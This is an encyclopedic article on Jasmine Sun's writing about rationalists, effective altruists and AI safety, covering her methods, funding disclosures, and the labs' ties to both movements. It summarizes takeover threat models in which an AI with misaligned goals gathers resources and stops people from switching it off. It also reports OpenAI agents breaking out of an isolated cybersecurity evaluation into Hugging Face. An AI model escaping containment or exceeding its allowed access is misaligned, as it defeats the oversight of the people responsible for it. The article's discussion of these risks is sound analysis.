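# Jasmine Sun's writing on the rationalists and effective altruists in AI safety

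## Who is Jasmine Sun, and which communities does she write about?

Jasmine Sun is a San Francisco writer who reports on the people building artificial intelligence (AI). She covers what Silicon Valley's researchers and founders believe, how they talk, and how they choose what to work on. Two communities that recur in her work are the rationalists and the effective altruists. The rationalists formed around blogs such as LessWrong, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area, to study how people reason, and they have long worried about AI. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and part of it prioritizes risks from AI. Both contributed to the AI safety community, which includes researchers, funders and advocates who work on severe risks from AI. Sun's remarks on these communities are scattered across essays and interviews that are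 mostly about other subjects, and many of her observations are about AI workers or Silicon Valley in general.

### Career

Sun has a sociology degree from Stanford. She lists AI policy jobs at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser; Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of former Google chief Eric Schmidt; and the International Climate Development Institute in Taipei. She also cofounded Reboot, a non-profit publication "by and for technologists", and its print magazine, Kernel. In 2021 she joined the newsletter company Substack. She built its first community features as a product manager and later led its core product, according to Lindsay and Catucci in *My Internet*.

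In 2025 Sun quit her job to write, with no other job lined up and about a year's savings. She published an essay every two weeks in her Substack newsletter and became a contributing writer at The Atlantic. On 17 November 2026 The New York Times announced that it had hired her for its Opinion section, to write a weekly AI newsletter and help with editorials on technology. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported these details in *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), an article about her funding.

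### An "anthropology of disruption"

Sun calls her approach an "anthropology of disruption". She interviews AI researchers and goes to conferences and house parties. She belongs to Interact, a fellowship of young technologists. In its interview *In Conversation with Jasmine Sun*, she described anthropology as close observation kept separate from judgment. She borrowed the idea of "thick description" from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who held that an observer must record both a gesture and what it means to the people who make it.

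Her example was a story for the Times about people who inject peptides, short chains of amino acids, that they buy on the grey market from Chinese factories. Her first impulse was to think they were insane. When she interviewed them, she found that they knew the health risks, trusted their own community more than the Food and Drug Administration, and were proud to be people who make long-odds bets. She called this a "frontier ethic". She came to see some value in a grey market that lets people experiment without official approval.

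She brought the same patience to AI. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, she described having hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at the frontier labs (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable models). Some were friends and others were strangers. She routinely asked them what they would tell an ordinary American 17-year-old who gets Bs and rarely thinks about AI. Almost all of them, libertarians and leftists alike, said they had no idea.

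Sun is interested in jokes and slang as a "release valve" for thoughts that people cannot voice openly. Her best-known example is the "permanent underclass", a half-joking term for those who would be left without economic power once AI does most work. She grants that most people who use the phrase do not literally believe in it, but she took it seriously because young workers told her they had sought jobs at AI labs for fear of ending up in that class. She reads Chinese internet slang in a similar way. Jackson Dahl's *Jasmine Sun is Silicon Valley's Anthropologist*, a summary of a long podcast interview, describes the memes of Chinese office workers as an outlet for worries about unemployment in a heavily censored culture.

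Sun studies people rather than machines because so few people shape frontier AI that their personal beliefs can determine major decisions.

### What the method can support

Sun finds people to interview through acquaintances. In *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay from April 2025, she recalled that she began by asking friends to introduce her to the "most AGI-pilled person you know". AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what a human mind can do, though definitions differ; an "AGI-pilled" person expects it soon and expects it to change everything. Sociologists call this method snowball sampling. It reaches people who would not answer a stranger's email, but it over-represents the well connected, and Sun's request tilted her sample further towards believers. When she told 80,000 Hours that the "vast majority of people I know" in the industry expect mass job losses within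 a few years, she was describing her circle, so her remark doesn't show what share of lab employees agree. Her interviews are much better evidence that a belief exists, and of how people defend it, than of how common it is.

Sun also leaves most of these people unnamed. She told 80,000 Hours about influential figures in AI who did not much care whether humans stay in charge. She withheld their identities because they had spoken off the record or under the Chatham House rule, which lets listeners repeat a remark but not say who made it. She probably would not have heard such views without promising anonymity, but readers cannot check the wording or ask the speakers what they meant. Sun said she thought these views were uncommon.

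Sun also has friends in the scene she covers. One of her examples of AI labs draining talent from universities came from a close friend, a doctoral student at Berkeley, who said that about half of her cohort had decided to finish early and join AI labs, though this is one person's impression of one cohort. Dahl recounts that a house full of Thiel Fellows, young people whom the investor Peter Thiel pays to skip or leave university, convinced Sun that she could be a writer and introduced her to her first funders. Dahl treats Sun's closeness to the scene as a credential, since sources who trust her explain themselves instead of bracing for an attack. But that closeness also gives her more to lose from a harsh verdict than a reporter flying in from New York would have.

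Sun has some safeguards. According to Dahl, she does about 25 interviews before forming a strong opinion, and tells her sources that she is not fishing for a quote. When a company makes a claim about AI, she asks independent experts about it. If people with no financial stake share a company's worry, as many do about cyberattacks and biological weapons, she concludes that it is probably not hype. She tries to speak to every group with an interest in a story, including Republicans and Democrats. She sometimes also asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, whether each group quoted in a draft would think it fair, as distinct from flattering.

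These checks work best on claims about technology and economics. An economist can tell Sun whether a forecast of job losses is plausible but cannot confirm what an unnamed researcher said at a party. Claude can only guess how effective altruists, for example, would react to a paragraph about them.

### Funding and independence

In a version of her newsletter's "about" page that predates her Times job, Sun wrote, "I do not consider myself part of any 'camp'". She gave AI critics, EA and "pro-tech" as examples of camps, and said she preferred to talk to everyone and then make up her own mind. On the same page, she thanked her funders: paying subscribers, Omidyar Network's Reporters in Residence programme, Emergent Ventures (a grant programme run by the economist Tyler Cowen) and an organisation called (m)otherboard.

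Sun's funding from Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, later caused trouble. In January, Omidyar Network (2026) announced that Sun would be one of nine reporters in residence for six months, examining the "communities, values, and subcultures" behind the AI industry. Each reporter kept full editorial control. The package was $50,000 ($8,000 a month plus $2,000 for travel) in return for one published story a month, according to *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, an advertisement on an effective altruism website.

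Omidyar Network also owns part of Anthropic, a company that Sun covers. In "Omidyar Network purchases shares of Anthropic", Omidyar Network (2024) said that it had bought the stock from the bankruptcy estate of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a leading EA donor. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that Omidyar Network paid $1.5 million. The stake was worth more than $55 million when Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026.

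On 18 November, the day Anthropic set the price of its shares, the Times published Sun's essay about a year of conversations with the company's employees. The essay did not mention the residency. The website ZeroHedge objected, and 凤凰网 relayed the complaint but noted that there was no direct evidence that any investor had interfered with her article. ZeroHedge also pointed to a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose main funders include Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in effective altruism. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that the grant had paid for an August story on data centres, which disclosed the funding, and not for the Times essay. ZeroHedge's report included no response from the Times.

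Omidyar Network had publicly announced the residency, and Sun had listed it on her own site. But readers of the Times essay had no reason to look in either place, and such a recent payment from an Anthropic shareholder should have been disclosed alongside an article on Anthropic's character. The Tarbell link is weaker because it runs through an intermediary and concerns a different story.

### The rationalists

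The history of the rationalists and effective altruists comes from the movements' own records and from other writers, not from Sun.

The rationalists' worry about AI is older than their community. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist then about 20 years old, helped found the Singularity Institute to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within a few years he decided that such a machine would probably be lethal. He argued that a system can be extremely capable and still have goals that take no account of people, and that almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and stop anyone from switching it off. Such a system would be an existential risk, meaning a threat of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

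Yudkowsky came to think that people dismissed the danger because they reasoned badly about unfamiliar things. From 2006 he wrote hundreds of essays on probability, cognitive bias and the philosophy of science, at first on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. In 2009 he launched LessWrong, a blog where readers could publish posts as well as comment. The essays, known as the Sequences, became the community's shared reading, and meetups formed around them, especially in Berkeley.

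The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. For years its staff did mathematical research on how to give a powerful AI safe goals. Its leaders later lost hope that anyone would solve the problem in time, and MIRI now campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, also owns Lighthaven, a former inn in Berkeley that it turned into a campus for conferences and long stays.

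### Effective altruism

Effective altruism initially focused on poverty. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people in rich countries are as obliged to save distant strangers as to pull a drowning child from a pond. In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. They relied on research from GiveWell, which two former hedge fund analysts had set up in 2007 to find out how much good a charity does with each dollar. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, named for roughly the number of hours in a working life, in 2011 to apply the same thinking to careers. The term "effective altruism" also dates from that year.

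Effective altruists moved from malaria nets to AI through a calculation of expected lives saved. If humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used 10¹⁶ future lives as a cautious figure in a 2013 paper. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, or a hundred million. No health charity can match that. Critics, including many inside the movement, reply that nobody can know whether a given grant changes the odds by 10⁻⁸ or not at all, or even whether it raises or lowers them. They add that multiplying a guess by a huge number makes it look like a result. Others argue that the calculation is unnecessary because people alive today have reason enough to act if AI has even a few per cent chance of killing everyone within decades.

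In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, posted a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong and declined to recommend it to donors. A few years later he had publicly changed his mind about the importance of AI risk. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation of the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy became the main funder of AI safety work while continuing to give heavily to global health. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

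The two movements share members, donors and Berkeley group houses, and the main EA discussion forum runs on LessWrong's code. But a rationalist need not give anything away, and an effective altruist may spend a whole career on malaria without ever reading Yudkowsky. The AI safety community also includes people whose fears about AI came from neither movement, such as Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible.

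Outsiders tend to confuse these groups. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for anyone who thinks advanced AI may kill everyone, and "decel" is a similar insult for those who want to slow it down. Effective accelerationists ("e/acc") want AI built as fast as possible and oppose restrictions on it. Talking to 80,000 Hours, Sun listed effective altruists and effective accelerationists as separate "little tribes" of Silicon Valley, alongside the progress studies movement, which asks how societies advance. She attributed techno-determinism, the belief that a technology will be built whatever any one person or company does, to much of the tech industry rather than to either movement in particular. She uses "AI populism" to mean opposition to AI that comes more from distrust of wealthy elites than from the technology itself. The term describes trade unionists, social conservatives and environmentalists,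 whom she met mostly outside both the industry and the older AI safety community.

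## How does she describe their social world and habits of thought?

For her first two years in San Francisco, Sun avoided both "AI doomers" and people who said they were "building the machine god". In her April 2025 essay *agi (disambiguation)*, for which she sought out believers, she recalled that their rhetoric had seemed "immature and willfully obtuse" for a community that claimed to protect humanity from extinction. They spoke in catchphrases such as "Feel the AGI". Then her friends began to convert. One, who was deciding whether to leave finance for a frontier lab, asked whether AI would be revolutionary or just a normal technology like the internet or phones. Sun thought the internet and phones were already big deals. She began using AI models every day and compiled a reading list of the believers' forum posts and papers.

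All this persuaded her that "AI really matters", though she did not yet call herself a believer. She worried that nobody had good answers about taxing the labs or changing schools. She also wrote that the jargon, timelines and risk scenarios in policy discussions came from "50 people in a hyper-niche subculture". She meant mostly Bay Area rationalists, effective altruists and transhumanists (who hope to overcome the limits of the human body through technology).

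The number is rhetorical, and the essay's own history of AGI complicates the claim. Sun traces the idea of a machine with "general" capabilities to the mathematician Alan Turing in 1947. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg (later a cofounder of DeepMind) coined and popularized "AGI" in 2002. Bostrom and Yudkowsky endorsed the term in a 2011 paper. Karnofsky preferred "transformative AI", which he defined as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Companies then adapted AGI to their own needs. OpenAI's mission refers to systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and The Information reported that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft set the threshold at $100 billion in profits. On this evidence, the two movements helped spread the term, but they did not invent it and no longer control what it means.

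### AGI as a shared faith

Since nobody could agree on a definition, Sun decided that AGI was better understood through "faith, field-building, and ingroup signaling" than as a technical milestone. Many of the AGI-pilled see their work as something like raising "a genius alien child": they must give it moral guidance while accepting that they can't fully understand or control it. Sun predicted that some company would declare it had reached AGI, people would argue about it on Twitter, and the outside world would look much as it had the day before.

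She compared AGI to the "tipping points" of climate politics. People who expect one fateful threshold keep asking whether they have reached it and swing between complacency and doom, while wildfires and species loss get steadily worse. She thought AI's harms, such as security breaches and job losses, would likewise grow whether or not anyone declared AGI.

In a footnote, she wrote that many critics of technology had "abdicated their actual job" of examining how new technology may change society. She blamed their fear of "critihype", criticism that inflates a product by taking its maker's boasts at face value. Debunking hype was useful, she wrote, but some speculation about the future was also part of the job.

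One reader, a self-described AGI sceptic, objected in the comments that sceptics were "so underrepresented in this debate". He disagreed with almost everything written by the doubters Sun had quoted, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the AI researcher François Chollet. Sun replied that she had set out only to summarize the views of people who think AGI is achievable, and that Chollet doubted today's language models, not AGI itself. But she agreed with the reader that the desire for AGI rests on prior beliefs about the human mind, and recalled several believers telling her something like "humans are just information systems, right?" Her defence works for the essay's history but less well for its conclusions, because a writer who passes judgment on AGI should also consider the views of its strongest opponents.

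### Candour, precision and footnotes

In *AI populism's warning shots*, Sun (2026) attributed one habit specifically to rationalists and effective altruists. They prize honesty and transparency even when this hurts them socially, in everything from "minor group house dramas" to how a chief executive should talk to journalists. She respected the honesty, "but not the total disregard for audience", since there is more than one way to say a true thing. She was writing days after two attacks on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and just after Senator Bernie Sanders had made a viral video largely out of AI executives' own statements.

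Sun gave a friendlier example in *my week with the AI populists*, her account of a trip to Washington in February 2026. Most effective altruists, she wrote, "tend toward technocratic precision over fiery sloganeering". Andy Masley, who leads effective altruism in the city, worries about AI risk and could have welcomed any popular complaint against the industry, but he wrote what Sun considers the best rebuttal of the claim that ChatGPT uses ruinous amounts of water. She respected this precision but noted that it does not always serve the movement's goals.

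In the same essay she joked that people in the Bay Area settle disagreements in "long, footnoted blog posts" marked "epistemic status: just a vibe". Rationalist bloggers often open a post with an "epistemic status", a note on how confident they are in it. Sun was joking about the region's nerds in general, and she has also picked up the habit of saying how confident she is. At the end of *agi (disambiguation)* she called her doubts about a sudden AI takeover "pretty weakly held" and promised to read more.

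In these essays, Sun writes more about how rationalists argue than about how they live. The Washington essay includes a jibe about a "polycule", a network of people in overlapping romantic relationships, but it comes from a social conservative explaining why he would not send his child there to play. One of her most vivid social scenes is about a different group. *Notes from San Francisco* (Schneider, 2025) includes her report of an evening at a Russian bathhouse with nine people in their twenties. Half of them worked at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose cofounder Marc Andreessen is a leading opponent of the doomers. They had organized the trip in an 87-person group chat with strict rules on attendance, and they talked about Nvidia's lobbying and the "Chinese century". In the same article, Schneider describes his own visit to Lighthaven for a meetup of readers of the rationalist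 blog Slate Star Codex.

### Yudkowsky, the doomers and "short-term harms"

Sun described the doomers most fully in *What Do the People Building AI Believe?*, a Galaxy Brain podcast interview with The Atlantic's Charlie Warzel released on 27 February 2026. She called them one of the largest factions in AI and named Yudkowsky, "founder-ish" of the rationalist subculture, as the best known. In her summary of his argument, a superhuman AI with strange goals will probably hack into people's computers, and people will be like ants to it. She said that many early researchers entered the field because they were more worried than excited, and that the doomers now disagree about whether anyone should work at an AI lab.

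Sun uses "doomers" as shorthand for people who think AI "is going to kill us all", a description that fits Yudkowsky better than most of the AI safety community. She said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that it was not uncommon for lab researchers to put the chance of AI killing everybody at around 10 per cent. Someone who gives those odds may see good reason to stay in the field and try to lower them, while someone nearly certain of disaster has reason to demand that everyone stop.

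Under *agi (disambiguation)*, Sun asked why so many of AI's "technical giants", such as Hinton, feared that it would go rogue. A reader suggested that they worry more because they believe more firmly that AI will become extremely powerful, and Sun accepted the explanation. It also helps to explain how doomers and enthusiasts can share an industry, since both think AI will become far more capable than most outsiders expect.

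Sun told Warzel that "at the beginning of the year" AI safety people would "kind of roll their eyes" when she said she was worried about job loss. In *AI populism's warning shots*, she dates this to early 2025 and recalls the reply as "I don't worry much about short-term harms." They saw unemployment as an ordinary misfortune, unlike extinction. She thought they were right to invest in technical safety but had a blind spot about politics, because people who lose their jobs can destabilize a society even if its AI models behave perfectly.

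Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* supports her account and offers a motive. The AI safety community has historically worried that everyday concerns would draw attention away from existential risk and might push it out of legislation altogether. People can worry about this without despising the unemployed. Some people in the field did pay attention to economics. When Sun asked in April 2025 where the good ideas on economic displacement were, a reader sent her links to work on "gradual disempowerment", the theory that people could lose control of their future step by step as AI replaces them in the economy and in government. In that theory, job loss is one route to catastrophe. Some safety groups have since allied with labour advocates and other critics of AI.

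### Has gradual progress weakened the case for a sudden takeover?

Sun also told Warzel that events had "challenged" the doomers' picture of how disaster would come. Her reasoning there, together with the closing notes of *agi (disambiguation)*, runs roughly as follows:

1. In Yudkowsky's picture, AI crosses a threshold, rapidly improves itself and takes over before anyone can react, so humanity gets one chance to build it safely.
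2. Real AI has advanced unevenly. It discovered new proteins before it could count the letter "r" in "strawberry". The business scholar Ethan Mollick calls this pattern a "jagged frontier".
3. AI also spreads slowly. Programmers may love a coding agent, but other industries do not hand over their infrastructure as a result.
4. Intelligence is not enough to seize power. Markets and institutions constrain even brilliant and wealthy people, and AI research itself needs time, collaboration and physical resources.
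5. Smaller accidents will therefore come first, and society will tighten its controls, as it did after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.
6. A sudden takeover is therefore less likely than the doomers thought, and AI is less risky.

The argument does count against one of Yudkowsky's older forecasts. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he argued that a single project could leap far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Progress up to early 2026 looked more like Hanson's alternative, in which many competing groups improve AI bit by bit.

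It does less damage to the case that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers adjust billions of numbers until a modern AI behaves well in training, but don't write its goals and can't yet read them from those numbers. The resulting drives may match the engineers' wishes only under training conditions, much as evolution gave people a taste for sugar that now leads them to ice cream. A much more intelligent system would pursue its odd goals in ways people could not foresee, and it would have no reason to leave them the resources they need to live. Developers can practice only on systems too weak to take over, so the first real test will be on a system strong enough to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can predict human extinction but not how or when it would happen.

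Every system that Sun had seen by February 2026 was too weak to take over. Slow progress toward stronger systems gives developers more practice, but that practice helps only if lessons from weak systems still hold for strong ones, which the two sides dispute. The slow spread of AI through the economy matters even less, because a dangerous system inside a lab would not have to wait for other industries to adopt it. *bending the curve*, a post on LessWrong, similarly argues that even if current safety measures involve almost no trade-offs, humanity may later need measures with serious trade-offs, such as international coordination, to keep control.

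Sun had told Warzel that "ChatGPT is not escaping its cage". In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August report by the independent evaluator METR. The incident undercuts her remark, but it fits the fifth step of her argument, in which limited accidents come before any catastrophe. It also resembles a guess by the economist Arjun Ramani, her guest in *builders vs. prigs (ft. arjun ramani)* in January 2025. Sun said that effective altruism would recover its standing after "another big prediction" came true, and Ramani suggested "Maybe agents doing something bad."

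Her own reporting also complicates her claim that progress was slower than some people expected. In *my week with the AI populists*, published the same month as the interview, Sun wrote that engineers talked about letting Claude write all their code, and that friends at the labs felt things were moving too fast for them to deal with policy. In June she told 80,000 Hours that two Anthropic products, Claude Code and the Mythos model, had pushed institutions that had long been sceptical of AI to take it seriously. If AI can write the code for AI research, there is less standing in the way of rapid self-improvement, though the research still needs the time, collaboration and physical resources in her fourth step. What she saw fits better with her point about unevenness. In February she wondered whether coding agents were a preview of what was coming for every other industry, or whether the labs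 had deluded themselves by "striking gold in one domain".

Her argument now depends mostly on its fifth step. Accidents do seem to come before catastrophe, but they protect people only if governments and companies respond in time. Even if no sudden takeover comes, her conclusion that AI is less risky does not follow. In a footnote to *agi (disambiguation)*, Sun herself cited the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes how a series of smaller AI disruptions could weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse from which it never recovers.

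### Insularity

Sun's charge of insularity extends beyond the rationalists and effective altruists. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in June 2026, host Zershaaneh Qureshi described AI people who live together, read the same books and go to the same parties, and asked whether this widened the gap with the public. Sun said it was "a big part of it". Many AI researchers she knew in San Francisco looked forward to a universal basic income, "infinite leisure" and immortality. She argued that most Americans want to work and that many don't want to live forever. She said the researchers don't notice this because they spend their time with people who share their hopes.

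Polls support her in part. She called basic income "extremely unpopular", but in a 2020 Pew Research Center poll, 54 per cent of Americans opposed paying every adult $1,000 a month and 45 per cent were in favour. Her view of work has stronger support. In a 2013 Gallup poll, about two-thirds of employed Americans said they would keep working even if they won $10 million. The same year, 56 per cent of Americans told Pew that they would not want treatments that let them live to 120, and 38 per cent said they would. These surveys are old, and none covered a world in which AI does most of the work.

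Part of the researchers' utopia is popular. Sun cited polling by David Shor's firm Blue Rose in which advances in health and science were among the most appealing uses of AI. Americans nonetheless dislike AI. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which voters' net opinion of it was worse than their opinion of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. That poll can't show whether voters object to Silicon Valley's vision of the future or to AI as they see it now. In the same interview Sun gave present-day reasons for the dislike, including poor-quality AI content and children cheating on their homework.

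Sun had suggested another cause of the industry's blindness in *my week with the AI populists*. Product managers use a rule of thumb that on a typical social media platform, 1 per cent of users write most of the posts, 9 per cent occasionally press "like" and 90 per cent only watch. People who work in technology tend to be in the group that posts, and many of them have found friends and jobs through the internet. Sun argued that they therefore struggle to imagine how the same products feel to everyone else. She said the internet had improved her own life too.

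Some in AI safety are trying hard to reach outsiders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a campaign to persuade the public that superintelligent AI could end civilization, using sponsored social media posts and partnerships with influencers such as the YouTuber Hank Green. It reported from an event in Berkeley at the end of an eight-week fellowship for experienced online creators. Jeffrey Ladish, a campaigner who had recently appeared in a viral video with Sanders, said the work required people to take what "folks here are figuring out" and explain it to the rest of the world. This outreach addresses the complaint that the safety community talks only to itself, but it is unclear how much the community will learn from the people it is addressing.

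## How does she think beliefs about AI risk have shaped the labs?

Ideas from a small community can matter a great deal if they reach the people who build AI. Sun explained why in her interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded on 4 June 2026. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Very few people can build frontier AI, which is why labs offer some researchers pay packages of $100 million.
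2. Those few people have unusual power over what the labs build, whom they sell it to and how it spreads.
3. A lab with few serious rivals can afford to act against its market incentives.
4. The personal beliefs of a few people are therefore "load bearing", and anyone who understands them can better predict what the labs will do.

Sun was talking about builders in general, not about rationalists or effective altruists in particular.

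Her first premise is well supported. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes companies competing fiercely for the same small pool of researchers. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to one researcher.

The second premise is weaker, because a researcher who is hard to replace does not necessarily choose the company's customers. In April 2026 Transformer reported that a deal allowing the Pentagon "all lawful use" of Google's AI had blindsided the company's AI researchers. Executives make such decisions, and researchers influence them mainly by threatening to leave.

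### The internet, DeepMind and Anthropic

The first of Sun's three examples was the early internet. Vint Cerf and its other designers believed that networks in different countries and institutions should be able to communicate, so they chose open protocols, which the internet still uses.

She took her second example from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of DeepMind. In 2010 venture capitalists did not want to back scientists who talked of building superintelligence but had no product or business plan. DeepMind was running out of money until Luke Nosek of Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm, invested millions of dollars in it. Nosek believed that AGI was possible and would be the last invention anyone needed to make.

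Her third example was Anthropic, whose existence she called a bet on her thesis. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not want its Mythos model used for mass surveillance or autonomous robots for now. Anthropic also refuses to sell to Chinese companies or the Chinese government, although it could profit from doing so.

Only the Anthropic example concerns beliefs about risk. Nosek was motivated by the belief that AGI could be built, which someone can hold without fearing AGI. The internet's designers had public funding and no shareholders to satisfy, so their success is weak evidence about companies in a commercial race. Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers also does not fully work. Sun told Truex in the interview *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?* that she had visited most of China's AI labs and that staff at every one loved Claude Code, which they are not supposed to use.

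### The labs' rationalist and EA ties

Sun came closest to crediting a particular group with influence on Galaxy Brain. She said that doomers had gained cultural and financial power by working at AI companies, and that many of President Biden's AI officials came from the safety-oriented camp. She did not trace the history of each lab. The public record shows close ties to both movements:

- **DeepMind.** Hassabis and his cofounder Shane Legg met Thiel in 2010 through the Singularity Summit, a conference organized by Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Besides Founders Fund, DeepMind's early investors included Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer turned philanthropist who also became a major donor to MIRI.
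- **OpenAI.** Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". In 2017 Open Philanthropy pledged $30 million to OpenAI over three years, and Karnofsky joined its board. The funder disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.
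- **Anthropic.** The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part; FTX led the second. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, joined the staff in 2025. She told Wired that year that she does not identify with the term "effective altruism".

This history supports a more specific claim than Sun's, that the two movements gave the labs introductions, money and staff when few others would. Yudkowsky, for example, helped DeepMind find investors, though he now wants the whole field to stop. The history doesn't show that fear of AI made the labs' products safer.

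### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 tested how far a lab's leaders can act on their beliefs. Sun described it in *AI vs. the pentagon*, a newsletter essay last updated on 1 March. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 that ruled out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the contract allow "all lawful uses" and threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label usually reserved for companies run by foreign adversaries.

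Amodei refused. Late on the day of Hegseth's deadline, Altman announced that OpenAI would take the work. He said it would keep the same two limits, but he let the Pentagon decide what counted as mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 5 March, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. A California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

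The dispute supports part of Sun's argument. Two chief executives faced the same demand and gave different answers, and Sun attributed the difference to character: "Altman defers; Amodei doesn't." But the Pentagon had a replacement within hours, so Amodei's principles had much less effect on what the military could buy than on what Anthropic would sell. This makes Sun's third premise important. Until shortly before the dispute, Anthropic had been the only leading lab whose models the military could use on classified networks, but the military could still replace it.

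Sun had already warned of the problem in 2025, in a passage she quoted in the same essay. She wrote that a lab might learn to control its models perfectly and still cause great harm, because it answers to "the market, a nation-state, a conniving CEO". She thought many AI researchers worried too much about misaligned models and too little about who would give the orders.

### Commercial pressure

Sun reported on commercial pressure in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, a New York Times essay published on 30 April 2026. In 2021 Altman had proposed heavy taxes on land and AI companies' shares to spread the wealth that AI would create. In 2025 OpenAI removed a cap that had limited investors' and employees' returns to 100 times their initial investment. Chris Lehane, a veteran lobbyist, had joined the company in 2024. Sun's sources said his team appeared to give low priority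 to research that might produce unflattering results, such as studies of AI's environmental impact. Lehane told her that he wanted economists to inform policy rather than do "niche" academic work.

Anthropic did not reassure her either. Amodei had warned for much of the previous year that half of entry-level white-collar jobs might disappear by 2030, yet the company had endorsed no economic policies. Its cofounder Jack Clark told Sun that lobbying for them was "the end of a very, very long chain of work." CAIS reported that Anthropic had also recently removed a core safety commitment.

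In *notes on AI, labor, and China*, a follow-up in her newsletter, Sun expected financial pressure to build smarter and more useful AI to outweigh Altman's stated preference for AI tools that help workers over agents that replace them. Agents are cheaper to run without a person involved, and OpenAI can't control whether a customer uses its products to help a designer or to avoid hiring one.

Beliefs seem to influence a lab most when it would lose only one customer by acting on them. By April, Anthropic was on course to earn $30 billion a year. The Pentagon contract was worth less than 1 per cent of that, although the designation put more of Anthropic's business at risk. Replacing human work is much closer to the core of what the labs sell, and Sun found plenty of worry about it but few commitments.

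### Why worried people build AI

Sun told 80,000 Hours that if she thought her work might displace millions of people and had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, "I probably wouldn't build it." She asked researchers why they were building it. The more common answer was that they hoped AI would cure diseases, make goods cheap and free people from demeaning jobs, and thought this made the risks worth taking.

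She was more disturbed by techno-determinism. An Anthropic employee might reason that if the company left the race, OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on, so it is better to stay and build something safer. Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, goes further. Its founders wrote that people can only choose whether to speed up the revolution or wait for others to start it.

This reasoning is plausible for a single lab, which may hardly delay AI by quitting because its rivals will hire its staff and serve its customers. The claim that nobody could delay AI is much weaker, since progress would slow down if all the leading labs stopped or governments made them stop. Techno-determinism is also hard to reconcile with Sun's own argument. If the beliefs of a few people can change what the labs build, the path of technology is not fixed, and believing that it is may keep the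 race going.

The third motive was money, because researchers who expect AI to make human labour worthless want to own part of a lab before that happens. But Sun wrote in *AI vs. the pentagon* that researchers join the field for the chance to affect the world, which they want "more than money, more than clout". Her Times essay reports that Anthropic staff have pledged billions of dollars to non-profits, many of which work to prevent AI catastrophes, so for these employees a financial stake is partly a way to fund safety work.

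### The "permanent underclass"

The Times essay explains the theory behind the phrase, which is that people have a short time to build wealth before AI and robots can do all human work. After that, in this theory, everyone stays in their current class, with the rich putting machines to work and everyone else living on welfare. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old founder who had dropped out of Stanford, described this year as a person's "last chance to be a part of the innovation."

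Sun told Truex that the phrase was "a meme and a hyperbole", but she treats it as a sign of a real fear. She interviewed more than 50 researchers, economists and policy experts for the essay, and wrote in it that most economists and AI experts do not expect the scenario. In the follow-up, she wrote that she had "no clue" how AI would change work in the very long run.

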